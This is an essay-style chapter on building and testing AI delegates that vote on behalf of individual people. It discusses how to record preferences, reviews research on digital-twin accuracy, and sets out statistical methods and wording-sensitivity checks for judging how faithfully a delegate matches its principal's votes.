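Suppose an investor who works for an airline wants companies to publish their greenhouse gas emissions. He makes an exception for airlines because he believes that their figures are already public. His record could be a list of votes:

| Proposal | His vote |
|---|---|
| An oil company should publish its yearly emissions | Yes |
| A supermarket chain should publish its suppliers' emissions | Yes |
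| A bank should publish the emissions of the companies it lends to | Yes |
| An airline should publish its yearly emissions | No |
| A carmaker should halve its emissions by 2035 | No |

It could also be a rule with exceptions:

> Vote yes if a proposal asks a company to publish its emissions or those of its suppliers or borrowers.
> Exception: vote no if the company is an airline.
> Vote no if a proposal would force a company to cut its emissions.

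Or it could be a principle:

> Companies should tell the public what harm they do, so that people can judge for themselves. I don't want to pay for a report that repeats what anyone can already look up. Managers should decide how to run the business.

The rule and the principle both fit all five votes, as long as he is right about airlines. Now suppose there is a new proposal for a jet engine maker to publish how much waste water its factories release into rivers. The company replies that the environmental regulator already publishes these figures.

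The vote list doesn't show which similarities to past proposals matter to the investor. The delegate would probably notice that four of the five past proposals asked a company to publish environmental figures and that he supported three of those four, which suggests a 75% chance of a yes. But if it looks for the most similar company instead, it will find the airline and vote no.

The rule doesn't apply, since waste water isn't a greenhouse gas and an engine maker isn't an airline. A simple program would find no match and have to ask him. A language model might stretch the rule to cover river pollution and vote yes, or stretch the exception to cover the aviation industry and vote no. One of the Stanford students, who had written detailed rules for his agent, expected it to do well on anything they covered and badly on the rest.

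The principle implies a no vote if the company's reply is true, because the investor doesn't want to pay for a report that repeats public figures. Of the three records, only the principle includes his reason, which decides the new case. But it leaves the most to the delegate's judgment. A model that favours disclosure could decide that the regulator's figures are too hard to find and vote yes.

He may also have opposed the airline proposal to protect his employer and thought of the more flattering principle later. To find out, the delegate could ask him about a proposal that would make an airline publish something that isn't already public. If he still says no, his job is probably the real reason, and the rule describes him better than the principle does.

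It therefore makes sense to keep all three. Agreement among them gives the delegate some reason to be confident, though less than three independent sources would, since they all come from the same person's answers. When they disagree, as they do here, the delegate should ask the person.

### How much the form matters

*Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (Ye, Deng and Candogan, 2026) compared ways of recording the answers of 100 people to a survey of about 500 questions. One record was the raw list of answers. Another was a three-part profile that a language model wrote from those answers, covering the person's background, how they make decisions, and what they value. Two small OpenAI models then used each record to predict answers the models hadn't seen, about what people would pay for products and how they would respond to puzzles about judgment.

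Accuracy was higher with the three-part profile than with the raw answers, by 1.27 percentage points for one model and 1.19 for the other. It was also higher than with an unstructured profile of the same length, by 1.05 points for the first model and 0.57 for the second, though the second difference could be chance. Deleting the headings or letting the profile's writer draw bolder inferences about the person made no detectable difference. Adding the part on what people value to the other two parts raised accuracy by 1.44 and 1.22 points.

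These gains are small and come mainly from the questions about prices. When Ye and colleagues gave each of the 17 tasks equal weight, most of the overall advantages were no longer statistically significant. Still, the pattern suggests that tidy formatting matters less than whether the record's writer looked for what the person values.

A short record can also be enough. In *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026), replacing a full survey history with a compact profile designed for the task raised a small model's accuracy from 57.3% to 62.3% on one set of answers and from 55.8% to 62.6% on another. Larger models that read the full history did not reliably improve on the small one. That study was also about products, and nobody has run the same comparison on votes.

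People may care about both how a record represents them and how accurately it predicts their choices. In *WeBuildAI* (2019), Lee, Kusbit and colleagues worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh organisation that passes surplus food from shops to charities. Staff, volunteers, donors and charities each built a model to vote on their behalf about which charity should get a donation.

Most participants built two models. For the first, they chose one charity from each of 40 to 50 pairs that differed in distance, size, local poverty and other features, and a computer fitted a weight to each feature. For the second, they gave points to the same features by hand. Both models then predicted their choices in 50 new pairs. For the 14 people with scores for both, the fitted models were right 83% of the time on average and the handmade models 78%. Results varied widely between people. One volunteer's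 fitted model was right 56% of the time and her handmade model 80%.

Of the 15 people who chose between a fitted model and one built from their own rules, ten picked the fitted model. Many had retrained it after writing their rules, so they may have picked it partly because it was more up to date. Four of the other five preferred their own rules because the rules better described what mattered to them. A fitted model might, for example, give steadily more weight to larger charities even though the person didn't think size should count.

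The fifth, who ran a shelter and food pantry, chose a rule that was 76% accurate over a fitted model that was 90% accurate. He thought policy should come from principles, and he didn't trust his own case-by-case answers. The accuracy score measured how well each model matched those answers, so he couldn't use it to choose between them. The mandate should record which model he chose.

Writing the rules also changed some people's views. One volunteer realised that she had sometimes favoured large charities and sometimes small ones, and decided that size shouldn't matter. If the nurse writes rules for her delegate, her views may also change and no longer match her earlier answers. The delegate should then ask her which to follow.

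### Fine-tuning on other people's choices

The Brazilian election experiment, reported in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo, 2024), is an early test of fine-tuned weights. It used 8,719 choices that 267 volunteers made between pairs of the 67 policies, about 33 choices each. The models are several generations old, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

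The researchers split the participants evenly into a training group and a test group. For each choice made by someone in the training group, they wrote a short description of the person, such as a young, college-educated, left-wing man living in urban Rio de Janeiro, followed by the two policies and the one the person picked. They included each pair in both orders because language models tend to favour options in particular positions. They then fine-tuned six models using LoRA, a method that adjusts only a fraction of a model's parameters (about 12% here).

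To test the models, the researchers gave each one a description of someone from the other half and asked which policy that person would choose. LLaMA-2 was right 76.7% of the time, GPT-3.5 Turbo 70.4%, Mistral 69.4% and Falcon 69.3%. BERT, an older and much smaller model, was right 50.8% of the time, about the same as tossing a coin.

In the comparison with party lines described earlier, the fine-tuned models did better than the party rule in 21 of 24 cases. The other three all involved left-wing participants who had picked one of Bolsonaro's policies. When both policies came from the same candidate, the models were right 65% to 77% of the time.

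All six models predicted left-wing participants' choices more accurately than those of conservatives and centrists, and college graduates' choices more accurately than those of people without degrees. The researchers retrained the models on equal numbers from each group before comparing them, so the gap isn't explained by left-wing volunteers outnumbering conservatives. If delegates worked this way, conservatives and people without degrees would get worse representation and might never find out.

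The models learned what people of a certain age, sex, education, location and political leaning tend to choose, but saw none of the test participants' own choices. Two people with the same description would therefore always get the same prediction. If 70% of the people who fit a description prefer one policy to another, no model with only that description can be right about more than 70% of them. Such a model could not detect the investor's exception for airlines. Learning from one person's record is a different task, so accurate predictions from demographics are weaker evidence for a personal delegate than equally accurate predictions from the person's own answers would be.

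Another part of the experiment came closer to using personal records. The researchers measured how well a sample of participants could reproduce the whole group's ranking of the policies, using *R*², which is 100% for a perfect match. A random 5% of participants scored about 30% on their own and about 75% when a fine-tuned model added predictions for other people. Training GPT-3.5 on some of each person's own choices helped even more. But a delegate has to be right about its own principal, and this test measured the group's preferences, where wrong predictions about individuals can cancel out.

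Gudiño and colleagues also compared fine-tuning with giving GPT-3.5 a summary of the programme of each participant's preferred candidate. Fine-tuning reproduced the group's preferences better, and they took this as support for using it to build personal agents. But the summary didn't record the participant's own views, so the comparison doesn't show that fine-tuning beats a good preference record.

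The models were also inconsistent. Only GPT-3.5 and Falcon generally gave the same answer more than 70% of the time when the researchers swapped the order of the two policies. LLaMA-2, the most accurate model, did not. The researchers also had no good way to tell why a model preferred one policy to another, which would make it hard for a principal to correct the model.

### Statistical delegates for absent voters

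A statistical model can learn from one person's votes alone. In *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout*, Shah, Abels and colleagues (2025) simulated a group that makes a series of decisions, with a personal delegate voting on behalf of each absent member.

Each option has a score from 0 to 1 on features such as cost and feasibility. As in the model for paired comparisons, each voter gives every feature a weight, but here the weights add up to 1. The voter approves an option if its weighted sum, plus some random noise, is above a personal threshold. The delegate sees only which options the voter approved in the past, and searches for the weights and threshold that make those approvals most probable. If it estimates a weight of 0.6 on affordability, 0.4 on speed and a threshold of 0.5, it will approve an option that scores 0.3 on affordability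 and 0.9 on speed, because 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.54. The voter could easily read and correct such a record.

In the standard set-up, 20 voters chose among five options with five features in each of 50 rounds. Fourteen voters with similar preferences formed a majority, and the other six formed a minority. The researchers ran this 100 times and compared three situations: everyone votes, absent voters count as approving nothing, and delegates vote for absent voters.

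They tested ordinary approval voting, in which the option with the most approvals wins, and three rules that keep track of past results to give minorities their turn. Absences can distort these records. Under Perpetual Consensus, for example, each voter's weight goes up by 1 every round, and voters who approved the winner then lose some of theirs. Someone who misses ten rounds loses nothing and returns with a weight 10 higher than before.

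Shah and colleagues measured fairness in three ways:

- *Longest dry spell* is the longest run of rounds in which a voter never approved the winner.
- The *Gini influence coefficient* measures inequality. If *k* voters approved the winner, each gets 1/*k* of influence for that round, and the coefficient compares the totals. It is 0 if everyone has equal influence. If the same 14 of the 20 voters got their way every time, it would be 0.3.
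- *Quota compliance* measures whether groups get their way in proportion to their size. If six of the 20 voters always agree with one another and with nobody else, their quota is 30% of the decisions, or three rounds in ten.

Absences generally led to longer dry spells and less equal influence, especially under Perpetual Consensus and Perpetual Quota. But they sometimes made approval voting fairer, because the minority could win when enough of the majority stayed away. With delegates, the results were typically not significantly different from those with everyone voting, although quota compliance was slightly lower under Perpetual Consensus and Perpetual Quota.

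The delegates kept results fairly stable until voters missed more than half the rounds. Beyond that, the delegates had too few votes to learn from, and fairness declined. This is a serious limitation for small investors with no voting history.

The simulation's assumptions also made the delegates' task easier. The simulated voters added up weighted features, just as the delegates' formula assumed, and the voters' preferences never changed. Absences were random, whereas real absentees may differ from the people who turn up.

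Shah and colleagues also checked whether delegates changed which option won. They counted a result as preserved if it matched the outcome either with everyone voting or with the absent voters left out, so a delegate vote that kept the wrong option in first place would have counted as a success. The study is good evidence that accurate delegates can make up for absences, but it provides little evidence about how accurate delegates for real people would be.

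### What each entry should hold

A position alone gives the delegate little to go on when a proposal doesn't quite match it. A fuller entry for the airline investor might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Position | Yes to companies publishing their emissions |
| Reason | People can judge a company only if they know what harm it does |
| Importance | 15 of his 100 points |
| Exceptions | No for airlines, because he believes their figures are already public |
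| Limits | Doesn't cover proposals that force companies to cut emissions |
| Trusted sources | The environmental regulator for figures, but not company press releases |
| Date | 4 November 2026. Ask again if he changes jobs |
| Based on | His votes on the oil company, supermarket, bank and airline, and his answer to interview question 12 |

The delegate will need to know how important each preference is if it has to give up one thing to get another, though this makes no difference to a single yes-or-no vote. The list of trusted sources matters when a vote depends on a disputed fact, such as whether the engine maker's figures are public. The list should include what he trusts each source for. He may rely on a campaign group's measurements without sharing its opinions, and a delegate that mistook that reliance for agreement would start voting as the group recommends.

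The date helps the delegate choose between conflicting answers, though the newer one isn't always better. It also helps to record what would make an entry out of date. For example, if the investor leaves the airline, his exception may no longer apply, even though nobody has asked him about it.

The last field records whether the principal stated each entry or the delegate inferred it. In one version of their profiles, Ye and colleagues required the writer to cite the survey question behind each direct statement and to label each inference from demographics with the fact and reasoning it relied on. Bolder inferences didn't detectably improve predictions in their test, so a delegate may lose little by staying close to what the person said. Gudiño-Rosero similarly linked Swiss lawmakers' votes, speeches and documents in a knowledge graph (a network of connected facts), so that an agent's claim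 about a lawmaker's position can be traced to the original record.

These links also make corrections more reliable. Suppose the investor learns that airlines don't publish the figures he thought they did. He deletes the exception based on them, but the delegate may have used the same interview answer to infer that he opposes new reporting rules for airports. If both entries cite interview question 12, the delegate can find the second one and ask about it. Without the link, the mistaken inference would stay in the record and keep affecting his votes.

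## Testing the delegate on votes it has not seen

The nurse has read her preference record and agrees with it, but that is weak evidence that the delegate will vote as she would. Fell (2026), in *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, had 12 British adults help design agents to represent them on home energy. Each person filled in a survey, read the description that a language model wrote from it, and spent about an hour in an interview correcting the description and trying out the agent. Most came to feel that the agent represented them well, and some thought it put their preferences better than they could themselves. Fell then gave each person and their agent the same five scenarios separately, on subjects such as power interruptions and charging electric cars. The results were mixed, and the agents' answers were more alike, more decisive and more abstract than the people's. Fell argues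 that helping to design an agent can make people trust it too much. The sample was small, and few people have settled views on energy tariffs, but few have settled views on many ballot measures either.

A better check uses held-out votes, which the principal has cast but the delegate has not seen. The agreement rate is the share of these votes on which the delegate chooses the same option as the principal.

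### Setting up the test

1. Collect the principal's votes before the delegate interviews her, as the Stanford class did, since the interview may change her views. Use the full text of real measures.
2. Set some of these votes aside at random, and keep them out of the interview and the record. Mark any that nearly repeat a measure the delegate has seen.
3. Choose the baselines, the simple rules that the delegate has to beat, before looking at any scores.
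4. About two weeks later, ask the principal to vote again on some of the held-out measures without seeing her first answers. The share she repeats is her test–retest consistency.
5. Have the delegate vote on the held-out measures, and count the agreements.
6. Break the score down by topic, by importance and by the direction of the mistakes.

A delegate that knows how she voted on one hospital bond can get a near-repeat right by copying that vote. Park and colleagues screened all 54,694 pairings of their survey and interview questions for overlap and dropped 27 survey questions. But real ballots contain near-repeats, so it makes sense to keep them and score them separately.

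The nurse can supply 100 votes by deciding how she would have voted on past measures she never voted on. At a minute each, this takes an hour and forty minutes. Recent measures are safer, because a language model may have learned the results of older ones, which could bias it towards the winning side.

She can use the held-out votes only once. If she looks at the mistakes, corrects her record and tests again on the same votes, the score will rise even if her corrections don't help on other votes. Picking the best of several versions also inflates the score. If she tries five versions of the delegate that are each right 70% of the time and make unrelated mistakes, the best of them will score about 75% on average on 100 votes, just by luck. She needs a second, untouched set of votes to test the version she picks.

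### Choosing the baselines

On a yes-or-no vote, a coin toss is right half the time, so almost any delegate will beat it. Harder baselines show what the delegate has learned:

| Baseline | What the delegate shows by beating it |
|---|---|
| The majority's answer to each measure | It knows something about how she differs from most people |
| Her party's position | It knows something about her beyond her party |
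| The same model, told nothing about her | Her record improves on the model default |
| The same model, told only her age, job and similar facts | The interview was worth her time |

The Brazilian experiment used a version of the party rule. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave four language models people's Facebook posts and had the models fill in a personality questionnaire as those people would. They compared the results with two baselines that used no information about the person: scores based on how people in general answer, and the same models' answers without the posts. The posts did not consistently help.

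A delegate that always sided with the majority could never change a result, so a principal has good reason to ask whether hers does better than the majority rule. This holds even though the comparison may seem unfair, since nobody knows the majority's answer before a new vote.

### A worked test

Suppose the nurse's delegate matches her on 78 of 100 held-out votes, the majority rule matches her on 70, and she repeats her own answer 88% of the time.

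A different 100 measures would have given a somewhat different score. The usual 95% interval for an agreement rate *p* on *n* votes is

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

which here is 0.78 ± 0.08, or about 70% to 86%. Halving the margin to four points would take 400 votes.

The interval only just reaches the majority rule's 70%, which might suggest that the delegate is almost certainly better. The two were scored on the same votes, however, so only the votes on which one was right and the other wrong can separate them. The results might look like this:

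| | Majority rule right | Majority rule wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Delegate right | 60 | 18 |
| Delegate wrong | 10 | 12 |

The delegate won 18 of the 28 votes on which they differed. If the two were equally good, it would do at least that well about 9% of the time, so its lead could easily be luck. If the same totals, 78 and 70, had come from a 10 to 2 split, the chance of a result at least that good would be only about 2%. If the two differed as often as they do in the table, she would need about 340 votes for an 80% chance of confirming an eight-point lead.

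The table also shows where the delegate improves on always voting with the majority. The nurse disagreed with the majority on 30 measures, and the delegate correctly predicted 18 of those disagreements. But it also got 10 votes wrong that voting with the majority would have got right.

Researchers often report a *normalised score*, which divides the agreement rate by the person's own consistency. Here it is 78 / 88, or 89%. That sounds close to perfect, but the majority rule, which knows nothing about her, gets 70 / 88, or 80%. A more revealing figure is the share of the gap between the baseline and her own consistency that the delegate closes:

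(78 − 70) / (88 − 70) = 8 / 18 = 44%

This figure is also more uncertain. The delegate closes none of the gap if its true rate is 70%, and 89% of the gap if its true rate is 86%.

### Why her own consistency is not a ceiling

A delegate could score above 88%, the rate at which the nurse's repeated answers agree. Random slips in either answer lower that rate, whereas a delegate that knows her settled view loses points only for slips in the answers it is scored against.

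Suppose she has a settled view on every measure, and each time she votes there is a chance *f* that she gives the opposite answer by accident. Her two answers match if she slips neither time or both times:

(1 − *f*)² + *f*² = 0.88

Solving this gives *f* = 0.064. A delegate that always knew her settled view would agree with her first answers 1 − *f* of the time, or about 94%. With 94% as the ceiling, the delegate in the example closes 8 / 24 of the gap, or about a third, instead of 44%.

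The 94% assumes that slips are equally likely on every measure. At the other extreme, if she were perfectly steady on 76 measures and answered the other 24 at random with equal odds, she would still repeat herself 88% of the time (76 plus half of 24), but no delegate could predict more than 88 of her answers on average. The true ceiling is between 88% and 94%, and asking her a third time would help to place it. It could be higher than 94% if she really changed her mind between the two sessions, because a delegate could then have predicted her first answers perfectly.

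Her 88% consistency is also only an estimate, with a margin of error of nine points either way if she voted again on just 50 of the measures.

### Breaking the score down

An overall score can hide failures on the issues the principal cares about most. Here are the same 100 votes divided by topic, with the importance points the nurse gave each one:

| Topic | Importance | Votes | Delegate right | Majority rule right |
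|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 50 | 20 | 12 | 13 |
| Taxes and bonds | 20 | 30 | 25 | 22 |
| Housing | 20 | 20 | 16 | 13 |
| Schools and other local matters | 10 | 30 | 25 | 22 |

Weighting each topic's agreement rate by the topic's importance gives the delegate 71% and the majority rule 67.5%, which cuts the delegate's lead by more than half, to 3.5 points. On hospitals, the delegate does no better than the majority rule, but 20 votes are too few to conclude more than that.

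Her mandate already requires the delegate to ask her about hospitals, and this result suggests that it should. Without those votes, the delegate is right on 66 of 80, or 82.5%. Both figures are worth keeping, along with the number of questions it would have asked her, because a delegate could score nearly 100% by asking about all but the easiest votes.

The direction of the mistakes matters once many delegates vote together. Suppose that in 17 of the 22 mistakes the delegate voted yes where she had voted no, and in the other five it did the reverse. If a whole electorate had delegates like this, support for the measures would come out 12 points too high. If the mistakes had been split evenly, they would have cancelled out.

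In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026) found errors of this kind when they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a small Llama model predict how Americans voted in three presidential elections. The models saw each voter's demographics, ideology and interest in politics. They were right about 85% of individuals, but the vote share they gave a demographic group could be wrong by 10 points or more. Querying the model several times and taking its most common answer did not help, because this does not remove a mistake the model makes every time. Telling it to be fair could double a group's error. Changing what the models saw about each voter made more difference. Leaving out education cut Claude's largest error for any education group by 64%, but leaving out race raised the average error across racial groups by over 40%. Neither change lowered individual accuracy, so measuring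 only that would not have revealed either effect.

If a delegate gives probabilities, as in the fund voting scheme, the test should also check whether they are calibrated, meaning that the principal says yes to about 90% of the votes where the delegate gives a 90% chance of yes. The *Brier score* measures this by averaging the squared difference between the probability and the answer (1 for yes, 0 for no), so lower is better. If a delegate gives 0.9 on twenty measures and the nurse votes yes on 14, its Brier score is 0.25, the same as for a delegate that gives 0.5 every time. Giving 0.7 on all twenty would have scored 0.21. All twenty votes would be yes at either 0.9 or 0.7, but a fund that added up the probabilities would overstate her support at 0.9. The language models in the vote-prediction work that Fulay and colleagues cite were well calibrated.

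### What ten votes can show

The Stanford class tested each agent on ten proposals. An agent that agrees with the person it represents 69% of the time will match all ten votes in about one test in 40 (0.69¹⁰ ≈ 0.025). So at the usual 95% confidence level, a perfect score is compatible with a true agreement rate as low as 69%.

Two of the thirty agents had perfect scores. *Training AI to Govern for Us* puts the chance of this at about 1 in 4,600 if the agents had been flipping coins. A coin gets ten out of ten once in 1,024 tries, and the chance that at least two of thirty coins do so is closer to 1 in 2,450. (The published figure would be right for 22 agents, so perhaps not every agent was scored.)

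The agents averaged 62%, so the perfect scores should be compared with what that accuracy would produce by chance, not with coin-flipping. An agent that is right 62% of the time gets all ten proposals right about once in 119 tests, and the chance of at least two perfect scores among thirty agents is about 1 in 38. If half the agents had a true rate of 50% and the other half 74%, the average would still be 62%, but the chance would rise to about 1 in 6. The perfect scores are therefore some evidence that some agents were better than others, but they give little information about how good the best ones were or whether their students' methods were the reason. These calculations also assume that the agents' results were independent, but all the agents ran on the same model and faced the same ten proposals, so good scores may have come in clusters.

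The 62% average is more reliable, since it comes from about 300 votes. It is further above 50% than chance would easily explain, but the class did not report how well always predicting the majority's vote would have done. The class later chose its three most divisive proposals for the mock legislature, so the other seven were presumably less evenly split. If students typically divided 20 to 10, predicting the majority's vote would have been right 67% of the time and beaten the agents. Also, nobody asked the students to vote again, so some of the 38% of votes that the agents got wrong may reflect the students' own inconsistency.

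### What larger tests have found

Surveys provide much larger tests, though of answers rather than votes. The 2024 version of Park and colleagues' interview study reported a well-known result, that models given a two-hour interview with each person predicted that person's survey answers 85% as accurately as the person repeated them two weeks later. In the 2026 revision, which uses a newer model, the model predicted 69.4% of answers correctly and people repeated 79.5% of theirs, which gives a normalised score of 87%. But always giving the most common answer scores 75% on the same scale. The interview closes half of the gap between that rule and people's own consistency, and the interview and survey together close two-thirds.

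Park and colleagues confirmed that this gain came from knowing the individual. For 200 participants, they compared each model's answers with the person's and with those of a model told nothing about anyone. The model that knew only demographics matched the uninformed model 75% of the time and the person 61% of the time. The model given the interview and survey matched the uninformed model 64% of the time and the person 73% of the time. The nurse could run the same check on her delegate. If it agrees with the uninformed model more often than with her, her record is having too little effect.

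Much less interview material might work almost as well. When the researchers deleted a random 80% of each interview, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%.

Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) built *Twin-2K-500*, a public dataset for tests like these. They asked 2,058 Americans roughly 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, finances and background, which took almost two and a half hours on average. They held out the answers to 88 questions, mostly classic experiments on biases in judgment and choices about buying products, and later asked those questions again. Given the rest of each person's answers, GPT-4.1 mini scored 71.7% at predicting the held-out ones. People scored 81.7% at repeating their own answers, so the model's normalised score, its score divided by theirs, was 88%. Random guessing scored 59.2% before normalisation.

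Random guessing does so well because the score gives partial credit for close answers. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the model predicts 6, the prediction is off by one-sixth of the scale and scores 83%. A model can therefore do well by predicting a typical answer for everyone. It can also be badly wrong on a political question without lowering its average score much. About 45% of the participants supported increasing deportations, while 74% of their simulated versions opposed it.

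Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, rescored these predictions against a stronger baseline, which predicts the average of other people's answers to each question. The baseline scored 75.6%, while the language model, which had a long record of each person, scored 72.7% in their reconstruction.

| Test | Model | Rule that ignores the person | Person's own consistency | Normalised score | Share of gap closed |
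|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues, interview | 69.4% | 59.3% | 79.5% | 87% | 50% |
| Park and colleagues, interview and survey | 72.8% | 59.3% | 79.5% | 92% | 67% |
| Twin-2K-500, as rescored by Ahn and colleagues | 72.7% | 75.6% | 81.6% | 89% | Less than none |

The normalised scores are all around 90%, so on their own they would suggest three similar successes.

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports 19 new studies of the Twin-2K-500 participants. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as whether people would share a news article or apply for a job. Models given a person's full record scored 0.748 on the same near-miss scale. Models given only 14 demographic facts scored 0.746, so the nearly five hundred extra answers per person made no significant difference on this measure. Models given no information about the person scored 0.734,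 and random guessing scored 0.629.

They also calculated, for each outcome, the correlation between the predictions and people's answers. This measures whether people predicted to answer higher than others actually do, so predicting the average for everyone doesn't help. The full record did better on this measure, with an average correlation of 0.20 compared with 0.15 for demographics and 0.08 for no information, though all three are low.

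A simulation can look accurate on average and still fail to predict individuals. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a thought experiment. If someone shuffled all the predictions among the participants, the averages would stay the same, but the predictions would no longer contain information about any particular person. In the paper's tests, simulated people often reproduced average results but revealed little about who differed from the average.

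Newer models have not clearly fixed this. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) repeated the Twin-2K-500 test with several later models, including DeepSeek V4-Flash and Gemma 4. Accuracy ranged from 67.8% to 72.0%, and most correlations were below 0.30. But none of these models is among the strongest at the end of 2026, and Park's better results came from a stronger one, Claude Opus 5.5.

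The choice of questions may matter more. *Synthetic Personalities* used a long-running German household survey and reached a correlation of 0.59 on held-out questions, three times the figure in Peng's study. The survey asks many questions about the same parts of people's lives, so a person's other answers were probably more relevant to the held-out ones.

### Separating the person from the average

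Ahn and colleagues divided each answer into parts to find out what the models were missing. Suppose people rate their support for a water bond from 0 to 100, and the average is 60. The nurse rates it 85 the first time and 75 a month later.

- The *item mean* is 60, the average answer to that question.
- Her *stable signal* is the part of her difference from the average that persists. She was 25 points above it and then 15, so the best simple estimate is 20.
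- The remaining 5 points, up the first time and down the second, are *noise*.

The stable signal itself has two parts. If she rates everything about 5 points higher than other people do, 5 of her 20 points come from that general habit. The other 15 reflect her view of this bond in particular, which is what a delegate most needs to know.

Ahn and colleagues then subtracted the item mean from both the real answers and the predictions, and calculated how much of the remaining variation between people the predictions explained. On 49 questions that the Twin-2K-500 participants had answered twice, noise made up 38.8% of this variation, so a perfect predictor could explain at most 61.2%. The language model explained 5.3%, about a twelfth of that maximum. Of the 61.2 points, 6.4 came from people's general habits and 54.8 from their views on particular questions.

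(This 61.2% is a real ceiling, unlike the 88% in the worked test, because it estimates the stable part itself. Predicting people's second answers directly from their first would explain only 0.612², or 37%, since the first answers contain noise too.)

The model did much better on the ten questions that asked whether people supported particular policies. On these, it recovered 13.4 of the 55.7 points of variation that came from stable views on particular questions, or about a quarter. On the other 29 questions, it recovered 0.4 of 49.7 points, less than 1%. The records included each person's party and ideology, which probably help predict their views on deportations but hardly help predict their answer to a puzzle about probabilities.

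Ahn and colleagues can't say whether the rest of the information was missing from the records or the language model failed to use it. There is some evidence that the model missed information in the records. An ordinary statistical model, given the same records, explained 15.4% of the variation across the 49 questions, nearly three times as much as the language model, though it had the advantage of learning from other participants' answers to the same questions. In both comparisons the researchers examined, the language model recovered less about people's particular views after fine-tuning.

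### From survey answers to a principal's own votes

A delegate trained by its own principal should have an easier task than most of these models. The Twin-2K-500 records were mainly about personality, reasoning and money, and were not designed to predict the held-out answers. The nurse's interview covers measures like the ones on her ballot, and ballots are about policy, where the models did best. Specific evidence also helps a lot. People's earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58% of their stable views, compared with 10% for the language model. Ballots rarely repeat a measure word for word, so a past vote on a similar measure will be less informative than an earlier answer to the same question, but probably more informative than a personality test.

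The principal can also correct the record, which the survey participants could not do. Fell's participants did correct theirs, but the results were still mixed. The Stanford agents had the advantages of being trained by their own principals and tested on real proposals, and they averaged 62%. They ran on a small model after a single class, so a better model and a longer interview might produce much better results. No one has yet published a test of principal-trained delegates on a large number of real votes, with a majority baseline and repeated answers.

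Such a test would not need hundreds of votes from each person. If 200 principals each held out 20 votes, researchers would have 4,000 votes to compare ways of training a delegate. They could also pool the votes where principals disagreed with the majority, which are the closest equivalent to the differences that Ahn and colleagues measured.

A good average would not guarantee that the nurse's own delegate works. Twenty votes are too few to measure its accuracy precisely, but they are enough to catch a serious failure. A delegate that is right 78% of the time would get ten or fewer of 20 votes right only about once in 200 tests, so if hers does that badly, she should not let it vote.

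## Testing whether wording or manipulation changes the vote

A delegate can match nearly all of its principal's past votes for the wrong reasons. For example, an investor might support every proposal that would make companies disclose more. Most of those proposals use the word "transparency", and the same few pension funds endorse them. A delegate that votes yes whenever it sees that word or an endorsement from those funds will score as well on his held-out votes as one that works out what each proposal would require. He will notice the difference only when somebody proposes a "transparency policy" that lets a company publish less.

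The order of the options can influence a vote in the same way, and so can the model's default. Testing on held-out votes seldom reveals these effects, because those votes come from the same kinds of ballot as the votes in the record, with the same phrasing and sponsors. To find them, the principal has to change a measure's text without changing its substance and see whether the delegate's vote changes.

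### Six versions of one measure

1. Choose about 20 held-out measures, including some that the principal cares about most.
2. Write five more versions of each. Reword it, reverse it so that yes means no, list the options in a different order, remove any claim about who supports it, and credit that support to a rival group.
3. Have a person check that every version would have the same effect.
4. Have the delegate vote 20 times on each version, in a fresh conversation each time, because a model can answer the same text differently.
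5. Count how often the vote changes.

Reversed versions of a proposal need the most checking. "Adopt the rule" and "repeal the rule" apply to different starting laws, so the reversed text should state what will happen after a yes vote and after a no vote.

Suppose a county measure would make hospitals publish how many nurses work on each ward. The ballot text mentions the support of a patients' group that doesn't appear in the nurse's record. She voted for the measure, and her delegate voted like this:

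| Version | Yes votes out of 20 | Votes for publishing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 19 | 19 | Publish |
| Reworded as a "monthly reporting duty" | 17 | 17 | Publish |
| "No" listed before "yes" | 18 | 18 | Publish |
| Reversed, so that a yes keeps the figures private | 16 | 4 | Keep private |
| Endorsement removed | 12 | 12 | Unclear |
| Endorsement credited to hospital owners | 3 | 3 | Keep private |

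(A result counts as clear if at least 15 of the 20 votes go the same way, which a coin would manage about 4% of the time.)

The delegate votes correctly on this measure in an ordinary test. But it votes yes both to publishing the figures and to keeping them private, and it changes its vote when the measure's supporters change.

*Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (Huang, Padó and Weeber, 2026) measures this with a *flip rate*, the share of rewritten versions on which a model ends up on the wrong side. It counts only versions where the model takes a clear side both before and after the rewrite. Here, two of the four versions that count are flips, so the flip rate is 50%. The unclear result needs reporting too, since a delegate could lower its flip rate by becoming vague. Recording only the most common answer would hide the 12 to 8 split.

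A changed vote isn't always a mistake. If the nurse's record shows that she trusts the patients' group on staffing, the group's endorsement should have some influence on her delegate's vote. People use such cues too. *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?* (2026) cites research in which people judged the same policy differently when it carried a party label, though those who had information about the policy gave that information at least as much weight as the label. The nurse's own answers may also depend on the wording, so a mirroring delegate whose vote never changes isn't necessarily the most accurate one.

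### How easily models change their answers

Huang and colleagues took 239 statements from voting advice websites, reworded them, and had four small open models rate their agreement with each version 30 times on a scale of 1 to 7. Reversing a statement caused the most flips, up to 27% for one of the smallest models and 14% for the most consistent one. Even rewrites that kept the meaning, such as changing an active sentence to a passive one, often moved the average rating by half a point or more. Asking the same question again moved it by only 0.2 to 0.6 points, so chance explains little of this. The larger models flipped less, but they also gave more neutral answers. None of the models was representing anyone, and a good record of a person's preferences might have made their answers more consistent.

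Some models also favour a particular word. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) tested five models on questions about legal texts. When an English question with two named options was turned into a yes-or-no question, all five answered "no" more often. Four of them did so even when the question asked whether they disagreed, so that "no" meant agreement. Braun found no clear pattern in German or Polish. The nurse's delegate favours "yes" instead, and asking the reversed version of the question reveals either habit.

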